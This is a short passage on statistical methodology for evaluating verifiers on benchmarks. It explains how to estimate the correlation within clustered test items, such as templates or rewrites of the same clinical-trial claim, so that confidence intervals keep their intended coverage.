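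A researcher can estimate the correlation ρ from the data, but not reliably with only a few documents. In Qiu's tests with ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage to only 85%, while using a correlation estimated from separate earlier data raised it to between 93% and 98% for single-answer scores. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, while a Bayesian model of the clusters did not. A researcher planning a rephrasing control could therefore estimate ρ from other verifiers' results on the same benchmark before deciding how many documents to include.

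The clinical-trial claims may be clustered both by trial and by original statement. The SemEval-2024 test set has about ten alterations of each statement, so some of the standard negatives drawn from it may be versions of the same one. The rewrites are also clustered by claim, because three models rewrote each of 50 claims, and the 150 rewrites therefore cover only 50 violations.
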